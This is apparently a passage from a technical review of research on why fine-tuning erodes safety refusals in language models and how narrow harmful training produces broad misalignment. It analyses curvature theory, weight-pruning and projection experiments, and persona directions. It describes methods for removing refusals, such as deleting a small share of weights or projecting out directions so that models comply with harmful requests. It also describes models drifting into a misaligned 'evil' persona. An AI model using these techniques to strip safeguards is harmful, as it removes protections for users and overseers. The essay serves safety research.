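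The basin's floor appears flat only when researchers score answers as right or wrong, or as safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of the correct answer changes smoothly. A yes-or-no score can hide a gradual decline. For example, if the probability of refusing falls from 99% to 60%, a model that always gives its most likely answer still refuses. They argue that this doesn't fully explain the flat floor, because inside the basin the wording of answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct.

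They also prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any fine-tune, provided that the user adds random noise to the weights before running the model. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of σ for each weight and the noisy model scores p on a scale from 0 to 1. After an update of norm r, its expected score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, they use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guaranteed score then falls to 0.5 at a norm of only 0.0038, or about 0.00000004 for each of the model's 7.6 billion weights. At a typical learning rate of 0.00005, Adam's first step moves each weight about a thousand times as far. The theorem is correct, but realistic fine-tunes are far outside its useful range.

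### Why random changes do so little

A short calculation explains why models tolerate random changes so well. Suppose that refusals depend on only d directions in a weight space with n dimensions, and that an update has length one and points in a random direction. Its squared components along any full set of n orthogonal directions add up to 1. No direction is special, so each squared component averages 1/n, and the d sensitive directions together receive an average of

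d/n

of the squared length. With d = 100 and n = 7 billion, this is about 1.4 parts in 100 million. The share also rarely strays far from its average when d is large.

Chen's group showed with 99% confidence that Qwen2.5-7B keeps its refusals fully intact in over 90% of random directions when the typical change to a weight is 0.01. Over 7.6 billion weights, such a perturbation has a norm of about 870, but its length within any 100 chosen directions is only about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. An update with a norm of 1 would move the weights equally far in those directions if a tenth of its length lay there. A small fine-tune can therefore break refusals that survive much larger random changes.

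Fine-tuning updates aren't random, because they come from gradients computed on real text by a network that reuses the same features for many purposes. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that updates lie 2.1 to 2.5 times as strongly along the model's refusal direction as along a random vector. This ratio shows structure that the random model leaves out, but it doesn't measure the share of the update in the d sensitive weight directions, because the refusal direction is a direction in activations. The choice of weights matters too. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which removing a specific 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect.

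### The Fisher matrix

Springer's group set out to explain how a fine-tune could damage refusals even if its first step avoided every sensitive direction. They start by defining a model's utility for a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, as the average log-probability that it gives to ideal answers. They assume that the starting model is already perfect at the skill, so that its answers have exactly the ideal probabilities. The utility is then at a peak, where its gradient is zero, and the damage from a small update depends on curvature:

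loss of utility ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, we take a prompt x, sample an answer y from the model, and find the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to the weights. We write this gradient as a column and multiply it by the same gradient written as a row, which gives a matrix. F is the average of these matrices over many prompts and answers. Its eigenvectors are directions that F stretches without turning, and each one's stretch factor, called its eigenvalue, measures the curvature in that direction. If the eigenvalue is large, a small move in that direction changes the model's answers a lot.

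Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and F has an eigenvalue of 0.01 along a and 100 along b. Changing a by 0.1 has an effect of ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005. Changing b by the same amount has an effect of 0.5, which is 10,000 times as large. The expected effect of a random update depends only on its length and the average of all n eigenvalues, so a few large eigenvalues among billions barely change it.

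The formula works for any behaviour we want to preserve. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), for example, uses it to choose training data that changes other behaviours as little as possible.

The assumption of a perfect starting model matters because it removes the first-order term. If the model can still improve at refusing, the gradient of its utility isn't zero, and for a small enough step the gradient term outweighs the curvature term. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it still requires the loss to be at least as large as the quadratic formula, up to a small error. This rules out any improvement from some updates, even though a real model could become better at refusing.

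### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector in the d most sensitive directions. The Hessian H of the fine-tuning loss is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

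1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε for a small ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The product Hg has a substantial component there: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ. The factor F^½ gives more weight to directions with higher curvature.

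The third part can overturn the second. At the start of training, the weights move with velocity −g. After a short time t they have moved by about −tg, which changes the gradient by −tHg and the velocity by +tHg. Adding up the movement gives

θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + ½t²Hg + …

The acceleration term is ½t²Hg. If g has no component in the sensitive directions but Hg does, training still drifts into them, and the distance moved along them grows with the square of time.

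This happens in the two-weight model if both weights start at zero and the fine-tuning loss is L = −a − ab. The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so training initially increases a but doesn't change the sensitive weight b. But the gradient along b is −a, so b begins to grow as soon as a does. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2.

The table compares this drift with a task that pushes b upwards from the start at a constant rate of 0.05. In both cases the safety loss is ½ × 100 × b², ignoring the tiny increase from changing a.

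| Training time | b with overlap from the start | Safety loss | b with curvature alone | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.080 | 0.32 |

Doubling the training time t multiplies the loss by 4 when the update overlaps with b from the start, and by 16 when it reaches b only through curvature. The loss is quadratic in the distance, which grows as t in the first case and as t² in the second, so the loss grows as t² and t⁴ respectively.

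### The t⁴ bound

Springer and colleagues prove that the curvature-weighted distance into the sensitive directions is at least

½γt² − ε′t − O(t³)

where ε′ is ε multiplied by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of F. If the other terms are negligible, the loss of utility is at least half the square of ½γt², or γ²t⁴/8. They write the rate as λγ²t⁴, although their formal definition of γ already includes the curvature.

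The other terms can matter too. The term ε′t is larger than ½γt² until t reaches 2ε′/γ, so with ε′ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the bound on distance is zero or negative up to t = 0.02. Until then, any small initial overlap can dominate and make the loss grow as t². The expansion also holds only while t is small enough, which leaves an intermediate range for t⁴ growth, and that range may be empty.

The proof has another gap. The quadratic formula for the loss has an error proportional to the cube of the distance moved, and that distance grows in proportion to t. The proof therefore subtracts an error of order t³ from a gain of order t⁴, and at small t the error is larger. If both had a coefficient of one, the bound at t = 0.1 would be 0.0001 − 0.001, which is negative and so doesn't guarantee any gain. The cubic error would disappear if the initial direction had no first-order effect on the probability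 of any relevant answer, as in an idealised version of the two-weight model, but the condition only requires that effect to be small.

Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as inevitable under the condition. That conclusion depends on curvature coupling, which the theorem assumes rather than derives. The argument would not apply to an update whose acceleration avoids the sensitive directions.

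The basin experiments offer a simple explanation for why refusals seem to fail suddenly. A smooth fall in the probability of refusing can look sudden when researchers count only whether the model refused. This explanation is simpler than the suggestion that t⁴ growth is responsible, and it works equally well if the loss grows as t².

### The Overlap Score

To test the theory, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and rank-64 LoRA. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests, and another language model rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5:

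| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
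| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

They report that all fine-tuning increased harm, but LoRA training on summaries or maths left Llama's score essentially unchanged.

For each fine-tuned matrix, they computed an Overlap Score:

OS = (R·vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R·vec(ΔW))

Here vec(ΔW) is the matrix update written as one long list, and R is a random projection that shortens the list to 4,096 numbers. F is computed in the same shortened space from 100 safe answers. The score is the quadratic formula applied to one matrix at a time, without the factor of ½.

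Under full fine-tuning, the score separated dangerous datasets from benign ones. The two sets of bad advice scored similarly to the explicitly harmful data, while summaries, random Alpaca examples and maths scored much lower. The researchers acknowledge one exception, the gradient-chosen Alpaca set, which did a lot of damage but scored close to the benign sets. They attribute this to noise from the projection or the variety of the Alpaca data. The maths problems look like another exception in Qwen, where they raised the harm rating to 3.42, not far below the 3.86 for bad medical advice.

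Doubling ΔW also quadruples the score without changing the update's direction, so training on bad advice could score higher just because it moves the weights further. Dividing the score by the squared norm of ΔW would test whether direction matters as well.

Under LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest this is because intruder dimensions change which directions are sensitive, or because LoRA makes curvature coupling more important. Either is possible, but the theory lacks support for LoRA, the most common kind of narrow fine-tuning.

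The score is presented as a way to predict harm in advance. It can give a warning before anyone tests the model's behaviour, but only after fine-tuning, because it requires ΔW. The test covers only safety degradation, not emergent misalignment, although both sets of bad advice are known to cause emergent misalignment.

None of these experiments measured t⁴ growth. The researchers rated harm only after training, so they had no curve of loss against time. A direct test would save the model every few steps and track the probability it gives to refusals. On logarithmic axes, the loss would have a slope of 4 under the curvature account and 2 if the update overlapped from the start. The rate of harmful answers would be a poor substitute because it can't exceed 100%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples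 raised that rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that using 5,000 examples gave 71.2%.

### Is sensitivity low-rank, and does it stay fixed?

Springer's group found that the eigenvalues of F fell off steeply in every kind of weight matrix they examined. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of that drop was guaranteed. Comparing skills is more informative. Guo and colleagues estimated F from 100 refusals and from 100 correct answers to science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27% for science. F was therefore more concentrated for refusals, perhaps partly because refusals tend to use the same few phrases and so produce similar gradients. Nadaf's persona directions, which concern a different behaviour, also had more curvature than random directions.

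The same study's results do not fully fit the idea that safety training leaves refusals in a sharply curved region. Training on 10,000 refusals reduced the largest eigenvalues for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After benign fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the largest eigenvalue for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, while the largest for science questions rose 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning breaks refusals by making this part of the network fragile again.

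Both changes in curvature could be effects of the change in refusal behavior rather than causes of it. The curvature was measured from gradients for fixed refusals instead of answers sampled from the model. When a model already gives a refusal nearly all the probability, the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero, so learning to refuse lowers the measured curvature almost automatically, and unlearning would raise it again. Measuring the curvature before refusals start to fail would help separate cause from effect.

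These results also suggest that F changes during fine-tuning, whereas the basic theorem assumes it is fixed. An extension lets the sensitive directions rotate, but it requires the coupling to outweigh the rotation, and the researchers measured neither. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) found less change. It took slices of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's loss on harmful content along directions chosen from gradients, and their shape differed by only 1.46% after fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible, because a broad slice can keep its shape while the curvature at one point, in one matrix, changes a lot.

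### Does training start out orthogonal?

Guo and colleagues tested whether benign data can make a model less safe without conflicting gradients. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that matched least. The model still complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. With a different ranking method, the rate was 66.7%. They conclude that gradient conflict makes the loss of safety worse but isn't necessary for it.

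This fits the curvature account, but the lowest-ranked examples in a dataset can still overlap with the sensitive directions. The first ranking also compared examples only with harmful answers, a method He and colleagues found unreliable on Alpaca. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that an example is orthogonal to those directions.

Other evidence points to overlap early in training. *RefusalGuard* reports that updates from ten harmful examples weren't orthogonal to safety-related directions in Llama-3.1-8B, and that the interference rose sharply during training. The rise could reflect curvature, but overlap is less surprising with harmful examples, for which Springer and colleagues also expect it from the start.

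Nadaf's first-step measurement is a harder problem for the theory, because the step on harmless chat also had a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the misalignment gradient. About 0.0004 of the step's squared length therefore lies along a single direction, while the random calculation gives only 0.000000014 along a hundred directions combined. The comparison is imperfect, since Nadaf measured a preference for misaligned answers and didn't measure refusals or check whether this direction was among those that affect them most.

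The optimiser can also create overlap with the sensitive directions, even when the gradient is nearly orthogonal to them. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent in very small steps, but most fine-tuning uses Adam or a close relative. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0.001) and the second weight is the sensitive direction. Plain gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first weight, but Adam's first step moves both weights about equally, so it overlaps substantially with the sensitive direction.

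A cosine of 0.02 might still be small enough for curvature to take over later, depending on the ratio of ε′ to γ. Springer and colleagues measured neither, saying that the second-order calculation required too much computation. That is true of computing the whole Hessian, but the condition needs only the product Hg. Researchers can estimate Hg by computing the gradient at the starting weights and again after a tiny step along g, then dividing the difference by the size of the step.

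## Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

If refusals depended on a small, separate part of the weights, a developer could protect that part and let users train everything else. Researchers have searched for such a part among individual weights and among directions. Some report finding one, while others argue that safety depends on the same weights as ordinary abilities.

### Removing 3% of the weights

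The best-known evidence for a separate region comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They worked with Llama-2-chat and gave each weight w an importance score:

I(w) = average of |w · ∂L/∂w|

Here L is the loss on one answer, and the average is over a set of answers. The product of a weight w and its gradient estimates how much the loss would change if w were set to zero, so a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.1. Each weight gets one score from refusals of harmful requests and another from ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

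Deleting the weights that mattered most for refusals stopped the 7-billion-weight model from refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tests also fell, from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tests have two options and three have four. The researchers therefore kept any weight that also ranked high in importance for ordinary instructions. Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights this way made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its accuracy stayed above 0.5.

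The researchers also searched for output directions that mattered for refusals, excluding any part that lay along the directions that mattered for ordinary instructions. In one case, removing the remaining directions made the model comply with 71% of harmful requests in normal use and left its accuracy at 0.58.

The second result is better evidence for a separate region. A drop in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 removes about 40% of the model's margin over guessing. In both results, any answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as compliance, even if it is useless.

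Freezing the weights that mattered for refusals did little to keep the model refusing harmful requests after training on 50 Alpaca examples. It complied with 85% of these requests when 67% of the weights were frozen, compared with 91% when every weight could change. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, reducing compliance from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

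Whether safety occupies a compact region may also depend on how developers train the model. *Mask2Shield* (2026) describes a model trained to resist this kind of deletion. After removal of the 5% of its feed-forward units most associated with refusals, attacks succeeded on only 18 of 313 harmful prompts, but about a third of its outputs were no longer valid answers. Removing 10% left no valid answers.

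### The alignment update as a safety direction

Another approach starts with the difference between an aligned model and its base model, V = W_aligned − W_base. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, treat V as a guide to safe directions. They multiply a LoRA update by

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

and use the result instead of the original update in layers where the two differ most. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harm rating from 1.058 to 4.66, on a scale from 1 to 5. Replacing the updates in every layer brought the rating down to 1.055.

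This may have worked by erasing most of the update. The model's score on a general conversation test also returned almost exactly to its original value. C rescales the update as well as restricting its direction, so it isn't a true projection. If V has singular values of 0.03 and 0.01, C multiplies the parts of an update along those output directions by about 0.028 and 0.003, so even an update lying entirely along V would nearly vanish. Shrinking the updates by the same amount without using V would test this explanation.

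A second experiment suggests the method is more selective. The researchers mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue-summarising examples, then corrected only seven layers. The harm rating fell from 2.63 to 1.30, while the summary score barely changed. But the benefit could come from the choice of layers rather than the direction of the correction.

V also reflects more than safety, so Bhardwaj's group built their safety vector differently. Researchers still use V as an approximation. *CSULoRA* (2026), for example, treats the main directions of the alignment update as practical proxies for safety.

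Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, studied the effect of adding refusals to a model that already follows instructions. Training Llama-3.1-8B only on refusals reduced the success rate of attacks on one test from 18.3% to 0.05% with full fine-tuning and to 0.45% with LoRA. Full fine-tuning also cut the model's general knowledge score from 54.5 to 9.3, while LoRA left it at 53.5.

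To explain the difference, they compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with those of the original matrix. The largest cosine similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the original matrix's strongest directions.

But random directions would also overlap little with the original ones. With 4,096 dimensions, the largest of the 64 similarities between two random sets of eight directions would typically be about 0.04, and the largest across a whole model would be somewhat higher. An update that avoids the eight strongest directions could also still overlap with thousands of others that the model already uses. LoRA updates for finance and code overlapped more with the original directions and caused more damage, so refusals may be unusually easy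 to add, but this doesn't show where a model's existing refusals are in its weights. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found a much smaller contrast in 14-billion-weight models, where LoRA updates overlapped only slightly less with the original weights than full fine-tuning did.

### Projecting updates onto the alignment directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the alignment update's directions are specific to safety. They used two Llama and three Qwen models and followed these steps:

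1. Find the singular vectors of the alignment update for each matrix. Put the k strongest output directions in the columns of U, and let P = UUᵀ. Multiplying an update by P keeps only the part whose outputs lie along those directions.
2. Fine-tune the aligned model on 20,000 maths problems to get a useful update, and separately on 4,000 harmful answers to get a harmful one.
3. Replace each update Δ with PΔ, which keeps the chosen directions, or with Δ − PΔ, which removes them.
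4. Repeat the test with random directions in place of the strongest ones.

They first measured the share of each update's energy that PΔ kept. For both updates, this share grew in proportion to k, at the same rate for alignment directions as for random ones. Harmful training therefore didn't move the weights especially far along the main alignment directions.

The behavioural effects were less even. This table gives the results for keeping half the directions, with accuracy on school maths problems after useful training and harm ratings from 1 to 5 after harmful training:

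| Model | Maths, before → full update | Maths, alignment half | Maths, random half | Harm, before → full update | Harm, alignment half | Harm, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
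| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

In every model, the alignment directions preserved more of both effects than random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that updates along these directions strongly change a model's behaviour, whatever it is being trained to do.

However, the alignment half had a larger advantage over the random half for harmfulness than for maths. In Llama-2-7B, the alignment half kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 25% for the random half. For maths, the shares were 60% and 50%, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy that could easily be chance. The two smaller Qwen models also showed a larger advantage for harmfulness. Accuracy and harm ratings are different scales, so these results don't establish a safety-specific direction,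 but a direction partly specific to safety remains possible.

The removal test is harder to reconcile with a separate safety subspace. The researchers trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the alignment directions from the weight update. Maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the alignment directions reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random directions did, but it lowered maths accuracy more.

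In the two Qwen models the researchers checked, general knowledge scores and refusal rates on harmless requests stayed steady, so neither a broken model nor excessive refusal explains the results. They also found no separation when they projected one layer at a time, or when they aligned a Llama model themselves with a different training method.

This test is limited because P restricts only output directions. In a rank-one update σuvᵀ, P changes u but not v, which determines which prompts the update responds to. Updates from maths training and harmful training could therefore push outputs in similar directions but respond to different prompts, and the test would not detect that difference.

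### Measuring subspace overlap

A safety subspace might exist outside the alignment update's main directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with each other. For each update, they took the fewest output directions that held a chosen share of its energy, and put them in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. With k₁ and k₂ directions, the subspace overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

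The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. For random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space, the expected overlap is max(k₁, k₂)/d.

In three dimensions, for example, a line along (1, 0, 1) has half its squared length in the plane of the first two axes, so their overlap is 0.5. This is less than the 2/3 expected for a random line and plane.

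All the pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. The largest overlap in the main comparison was between the maths and harmful updates, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. This counts against safety having its own subspace. If it did, we would expect alignment training and harmful fine-tuning to share it, because they change safety in opposite ways and the measure ignores sign.

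Part of this could come from the training recipe. The maths and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, while the alignment update came from much more extensive training by Meta or Alibaba. Comparing two harmless fine-tunes on unrelated subjects would show how much overlap the recipe alone produces.

Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models only on safe answers, to separate safety from the rest of alignment. The resulting update overlapped most with the maths update. But this training barely made the models safe, so the update contained little safety-related change to detect. Llama-2-7B's harm rating fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's chat version.

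### Searching with different datasets

If a safety region is a fixed part of a model, researchers should find roughly the same weights whichever harmful requests they use to look for it. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes this a requirement for a safety region, along with the requirement that changing the region must affect safety but not other abilities.

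They tested four published search methods, including the one Wei and colleagues used. With each method, they found one region for each of ten datasets, then divided the number of components in all ten regions by the number in at least one. Most of the ratios were between 0.28 and 0.72. One method, which searches LoRA weights, gave a ratio of 0.01 on a Mistral model. For a method that picks out whole layers, they couldn't reproduce the step that identifies the final region.

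These overlaps are lower than a fixed region would give, but far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights in common. Requiring agreement among all ten datasets is also strict, because one unusual dataset can lower the overlap a lot. In one test, adding a dataset from the same source as the others cut the overlap by 3.3%, while adding one from a different source cut it by 23.7%.

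More seriously, much of the shared region also supports ordinary abilities. When Li and colleagues excluded components that mattered for ordinary instructions, the overlap for a method that searches rows and columns of the matrices fell from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19. Wei and colleagues needed the same exclusion to remove refusals without ruining the model, so the weights they deleted probably depended on the data used to find them.

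Their deletion result could still be right. Refusing a request takes several steps, and breaking any one of them could be enough to prevent the refusal. Different datasets might then identify different weights that all matter.

### A loss surface that keeps its shape

The loss surface provides less direct evidence. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuning barely changed the shape of slices of the loss surface for harmful content, but slices for general instructions differed by 20.37%. The paper also found that, across six models, losses on individual examples before and after fine-tuning had a correlation between 0.77 and 0.995 for harmful content, but no higher than 0.55 for general instructions or the fine-tuning task.

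The paper proposes that fine-tuning leaves safety mechanisms largely intact and shifts them to less influential parts of the weight space. This would help explain why refusals can be easy to restore, but it doesn't follow from the measurements. If three losses fall from 8, 9 and 10 to 5, 6 and 7, the correlation between the old and new losses is 1, though all three examples have become much more likely. A slice can also keep its shape while the model moves to a lower point on it. Benign fine-tuning may change the loss on harmful text less because its training data contains no such text. Measuring the probability of refusals in the same slices would be more informative.

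### Necessary without being specific

A set of weights is necessary for safety if removing it destroys refusals, and specific to safety if removing it leaves other abilities intact. Wei and colleagues first deleted the weights that mattered most for refusals. These were necessary for safety but not specific to it, because the model also needed them to answer ordinary questions. This is unsurprising, since a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful.

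Their later deletions show that some weights and directions in Llama-2-chat are fairly specific to safety, while Ponkshe and colleagues' results show that the main directions of alignment training are not. Both findings can be true because a small set of weights need not correspond to a small set of output directions. Changing one weight in a matrix changes one output coordinate, which is usually a mixture of all the alignment update's singular vectors, so a change to a few weights can spread across every direction in the projection test.

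Springer and colleagues define sensitive directions by curvature. These are different again, because alignment training need not have moved the weights along them. Ponkshe and colleagues' result is compatible with evidence that removing a single activation direction can stop a model from refusing. They accept that such directions give local control over refusals in a particular model, but dispute that they form a stable subspace reserved for safety.

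Safety might also be easier to separate from other concepts in a different coordinate system. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that safety directions are hard to find with ordinary LoRA training because they are entangled with unrelated concepts. Its method builds a subspace from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Less entangled features would make safety easier to target, but researchers would still need to check that changing them doesn't affect other abilities.

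### What each side would have to show

To establish that a separate safety region exists, researchers would need to find it with one set of harmful requests and show that removing it stops the model from refusing quite different ones. The model would have to keep its other abilities, including writing coherent answers. Removing equally important weights chosen without regard to safety should damage refusals much less. To be useful in a defence, protecting the region would also have to preserve refusals during fine-tuning, but when Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified, this mostly failed.

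To show that safety has no separate region in the weights, researchers need a test that could find one if it existed. They could train a model to refuse requests on a single topic using a small adapter, merge the adapter into the weights, and check whether the projection method recovers that change. They would also need to restrict both input and output directions, and search for the subspace that best separates harmful from useful updates. If that search found the planted refusals but nothing comparable for a model's ordinary safety training, it would be much stronger evidence that harmful and useful updates can't be separated linearly.

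## Why different bad lessons produce the same broad misalignment

Insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless financial tips have little in common as text, but training on any of them can make a model give harmful answers to the same unrelated questions. Work on refusals doesn't explain this, because safety degradation is a different failure. We need to know what the bad datasets share, and why training on one changes the model so broadly.

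### Three explanations

Nadaf contrasts two accounts, one of which is the inference account, where bad data is evidence about who is speaking. Writers who are reckless about one subject tend to be reckless about others, so representing a writer's character helps a model predict text on any subject. On this account, fine-tuning on thousands of harmful answers shifts that representation, which changes the model's answers wherever the representation is used. This would explain the result of the educational control in the original experiment, where the user's request gives an innocent reason for the insecure code. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which part of a language model might count as a mind, takes a similar view and describes the fine-tuned models as having moved into a coherent "evil" persona.

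On the accumulation account, broad misalignment is a by-product of optimisation. Training changes weights in ways that lower the loss, but some of those weights also affect unrelated answers, and the side effects add up. This can happen even if the model has no representation of character.

The accounts make different predictions. If the inference account is right, blocking one particular subspace during training should prevent broad misalignment, and spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects should increase it. Nadaf also counts the link between insecure code and misaligned answers at the first training step as support for the inference account. This evidence is weaker because gradients can overlap before training for many reasons, and the first step on harmless chat pushed the model in the same direction.

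A third view is that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo's group that supports this with measures of efficiency and stability. The earlier rank-one example shows how it could happen. The vector that changed only the training prompt was about 10% longer than the one that also changed an unrelated prompt, because it needed an extra component to cancel the side effect. Gradient descent on the training prompt alone never adds that component, because doing so doesn't lower the loss. This view is compatible with both of Nadaf's accounts. A representation of character could make the general solution easier to reach, but so could any other feature that the prompts share.

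Zhang's group tried to reach a narrower solution by changing how the step size varied during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the step size smoothly, restarted it or cycled it up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better answers to unrelated questions than the other. The largest advantage they found shrank as they added evaluation questions, so it was probably mostly noise.

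This suggests that training rarely finds a narrow solution by accident. It doesn't show that no such solution exists, because none of the schedules rewarded the model for keeping its other answers unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the runs may all have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima that were equally misaligned.

### A persona subspace in the original model

Nadaf searched for a representation of character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning:

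1. The model writes an answer to a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. The model processes that answer again after a system prompt that describes the speaker as giving reckless, harmful guidance, and once more after one that describes a careful, helpful speaker.
3. Subtracting the average activation for the careful speaker from the one for the reckless speaker gives a difference vector.

The answer is identical both times, so the difference comes from the system prompts. Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) at 24 layers. For each domain, the four main directions of the differences form a persona subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

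The subspaces of two domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 4/5,120 = 0.00078 for random subspaces. All six pairs of domains scored between 0.479 and 0.545, including those with code, the subject of the original experiment.

This overlap is less remarkable than the comparison with random subspaces suggests. When Nadaf contrasted writing styles instead of characters, the overlap was 0.801, and contrasting topics gave 0.455. Almost any consistent contrast between prompts seems to have a similar effect in every domain. Nadaf's more useful test was whether the persona directions were just style directions. After combining the four domains, the persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.182 with the style subspace and 0.097 with the topic subspace. The persona directions are therefore mostly distinct from both, though they aren't independent of style.

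The experiment can't show when the persona directions first appeared, because the model had already had instruction training. Drake and Eberstadt found that they could already read a persona direction in the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model. A classifier based on it scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Removing and injecting the persona

To test whether misalignment depends on these directions, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing them from its activations at three middle layers. If the columns of Q are the persona directions at a layer, each activation h becomes

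h − QQᵀh

Nadaf turned this projection off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned. A separate experiment did not change training and applied the projection only while an already misaligned model was answering questions.

| Directions removed | Misaligned answers, removal during training | Misaligned answers, removal after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 27.9% |
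| Persona | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Random | 27.5% | 28.2% |

Removal during training also worked over two passes through the data, and with extreme sports advice in place of financial advice.

However, the model also stopped giving the bad financial advice it was being trained to give. The share of in-character answers to financial questions fell from 90.2% to zero. We can't learn much from this fall, because the same alignment score determines both this share and the rate of broad misalignment, so anything that improves every answer will lower both. But it means the experiment didn't separate broad misalignment from the narrow lesson. The persona directions might carry a general character, as Nadaf proposes, or the model might need them to learn harmful advice of any kind. Nadaf also acknowledges that the projection may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character, and didn't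 test for this.

The random control is also imperfect, because four random directions account for less than 0.1% of a typical activation's squared length, while the persona directions account for much more. Removing other heavily used directions would be a fairer comparison. Still, removing the persona directions seems unlikely to have caused general damage to the model, since average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3.

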